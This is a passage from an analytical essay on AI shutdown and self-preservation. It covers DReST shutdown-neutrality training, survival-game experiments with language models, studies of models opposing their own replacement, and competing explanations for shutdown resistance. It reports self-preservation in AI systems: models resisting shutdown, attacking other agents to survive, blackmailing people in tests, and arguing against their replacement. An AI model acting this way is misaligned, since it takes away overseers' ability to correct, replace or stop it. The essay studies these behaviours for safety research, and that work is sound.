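where n is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Take λ = 0.9, two lengths and four perfect runs. An agent that always delays shutdown earns 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 3.70. One that alternates between long and short runs earns 1 + 1.05 + 1 + 1.05 = 4.11. The agent can't tell the runs in a series apart, so it can't alternate on purpose, and its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

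In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried this reward on neural networks. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing each half the time. On new grids, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, while DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% for the ordinary PPO agents and 64% for the ordinary A2C agents.

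That measure leaves out the coins an agent gives up by choosing a short run. Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and in Crafter that loss could come from neglecting survival. An agent that was neutral about death as well as shutdown would never walk ten steps to a lake, because the trip delays its achievements however long it lives. To play well, it would have to be neutral about shutdown but still try to avoid dying of thirst, so training would have to teach it to distinguish shutdown from death.

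The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tests four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each prompt describes a task scored from 0 to 10 and lets the model change the odds of an earlier or later shutdown. In one example, a model can make a later shutdown more likely by writing a script. The time this takes lowers its score by 2 at either shutdown time, but the average score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5 because a later shutdown leaves time for better work. The table shows how often models chose to change the odds.

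| Effect of changing the odds | Before fine-tuning | After DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Later shutdown, higher average score, lower score at each time | 80.5–98.7% | 66.2–93.4% |
| Lower average score and lower score at each time | 1.0–5.5% | 2.7–7.8% |
| Earlier shutdown, at a cost to the work | 0.0–1.4% | 0.1–2.4% |
| Earlier shutdown, better score at each time | 97.6–99.6% | 91.7–98.4% |

DReST made the models less likely to give something up for a later shutdown, but most still did. Before fine-tuning, the models almost always accepted an earlier shutdown when it improved the work, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for staying on. However, the prompts make the score very prominent and give the model almost nothing else to base its choice on.

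### Language models in a survival world

A Crafter agent learns about death by dying in the game, but a language model has been trained on text about hunger, murder and sacrifice before it starts to play. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight such models in a 30 by 30 grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 by stepping on a food source, and dies if it runs out. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but gives the agents no goal.

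In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers told it in one added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 16.7%.

| Model | Attacked, default prompt | Attacked, told it is a game | Shared energy, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
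| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials by default and in one of six when told it was a game. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time.

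Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's restraint in the game version shows that its attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. I think the restraint fits a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the model continues whatever story the prompt seems to begin, and mentioning a game changes that story. Killing the neighbour was of little use in any case, since it brought at most 20 more units, enough to stand still for 20 steps in a world with nothing to eat.

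The researchers also told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. In some trials the route was safe, and in others it crossed poison that the prompt said would soon kill them. GPT-4o set out for the treasure in every safe trial but in only a third of the poisoned ones. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro set out every time. Those three got only 6.7 cells north on average when there was poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, GPT-4o lost no treasure by avoiding the poison, and the test can't distinguish a wish to live from a sensible reading of the task.

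### Models that judge their own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's advice on replacing one AI system with another changed with the role it was given. The model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, which scored up to five percentage points better on standard tests. The scores were the same both times. They counted a pair of answers as biased if the model rejected the upgrade when playing the current system but recommended it when playing the replacement.

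Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering. When the researchers asked models to judge as outsiders, their verdicts mostly matched the ones they gave in the replacement's role, so the inconsistency came mainly from the role of the system facing removal.

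The low rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't clearly a sign of good judgement, because in a separate test with real model names it often agreed to be replaced by weaker systems. The high rates are also hard to interpret. The prompt assigns the role, so a model that argues for keeping the current system may be playing the part well without having any preference for its own continued operation.

The experiment gives some idea of what a language model treats as its "self". Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini-3-Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. In a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, the bias fell from 33.2% to 16.7% when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system. Migliarini and colleagues can't say whether this preference for the same product family comes from text about those products or from deliberate training.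 If being continued in an improved version counts as surviving, a Crafter network survives each time the player it controls dies.

### Three explanations

Researchers have repeatedly found that some language models resist shutdown in tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report that some agents cite unfinished work and carry on even after verifying that the shutdown request is genuine. The models could be imitating what people write, protecting a task, or repeating habits from reinforcement learning on long tasks. These explanations can all be true at once. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet use the evidence to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the test scenarios trigger.

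Imitation best explains the Sugarscape attacks, since those agents had no task to protect and had never died in that world. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic attributes its model Claude's attempts to blackmail people in tests to a narrower source, internet writing that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

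Two experiments from 2026 changed models' training text to test its influence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments), with and without material about AI. Removing that material reduced misaligned behaviour, and adding invented stories about misbehaving AI modestly increased it. The experiment measured misalignment in general, and the filtered models had still read about people fighting to survive. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a small model on answers that argued for its own continuation. The model then argued against shutdown and replacement in 36 new scenarios, most strongly when the training answers had explicitly stated its personal stake. Acting as a university help desk, for instance, it recommended keeping itself available during a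 migration when the user had asked only for a short note. Text alone can therefore produce the behaviour, though this doesn't show that text is the main source in commercial models.

The task explanation applies the convergence argument to language models. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) names agents' tools and awareness of their situation as further causes. Agents cite unfinished work, which fits the task explanation, though a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its choice. The four models that accepted an earlier shutdown for a better score are stronger evidence, because they had to give up running longer to do better at the task. In some cases, models may resist shutdown only because they are confused about which instruction comes first. Thorstad cites a DeepMind test in which clearer instructions about how to shut down removed the resistance in three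 leading models.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is the explanation closest to Crafter. If a language model is rewarded only for finished work, it gets no reward when a run stops early, so training could strengthen whatever keeps runs going. There is little direct evidence for this so far. Anthropic said that the training after pretraining had made the blackmail neither worse nor better. In the replacement test, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, which had received extra reinforcement learning, was much less biased than the ordinary version. But reasoning itself may account for that, since switching it off in the smaller Qwen3-8B, without changing the network, raised the bias from 41.6% to 85.6%.

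Survival games are most relevant to this third explanation. They suggest that an agent is most likely to learn a habit of avoiding an ending when the ending comes up often in training, the agent can act to avoid it, and the lost reward isn't too far in the future. The Minecraft agent rewarded for items shows how easily this learning can fail without these conditions. The off-switch grid shows that how an algorithm records interruptions can also determine whether the agent learns to avoid them. To test the explanation in language models, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same long tasks, adding avoidable early stops for only one copy. If that copy later resisted shutdown more, imitation couldn't explain the difference, because both copies would have read the same text.

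Crafter agents have to learn about death from experience, so they provide less evidence about a model that infers from a description that shutdown would interrupt its task. Games can still help distinguish two motives for survival. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines one agent that maximises the discounted number of steps it is alive and another that maximises reward and survives only as a means to it. It holds that behaviour alone cannot distinguish them, which is true while survival and reward go together. In Crafter, they separate once the agent has no achievements left to earn. At that point, Park and colleagues' agent with the standard reward ended its episodes early, while those with a penalty for dying did not. A language model could be tested in a similar way after it has finished its work and has nothing left to gain by staying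 on.

The most relevant game result on imitation comes from VPT, whose first policy learned to hunt and eat purely by copying people. Someone who saw only the finished policy could easily have mistaken this behavior for a survival drive learned from hunger.
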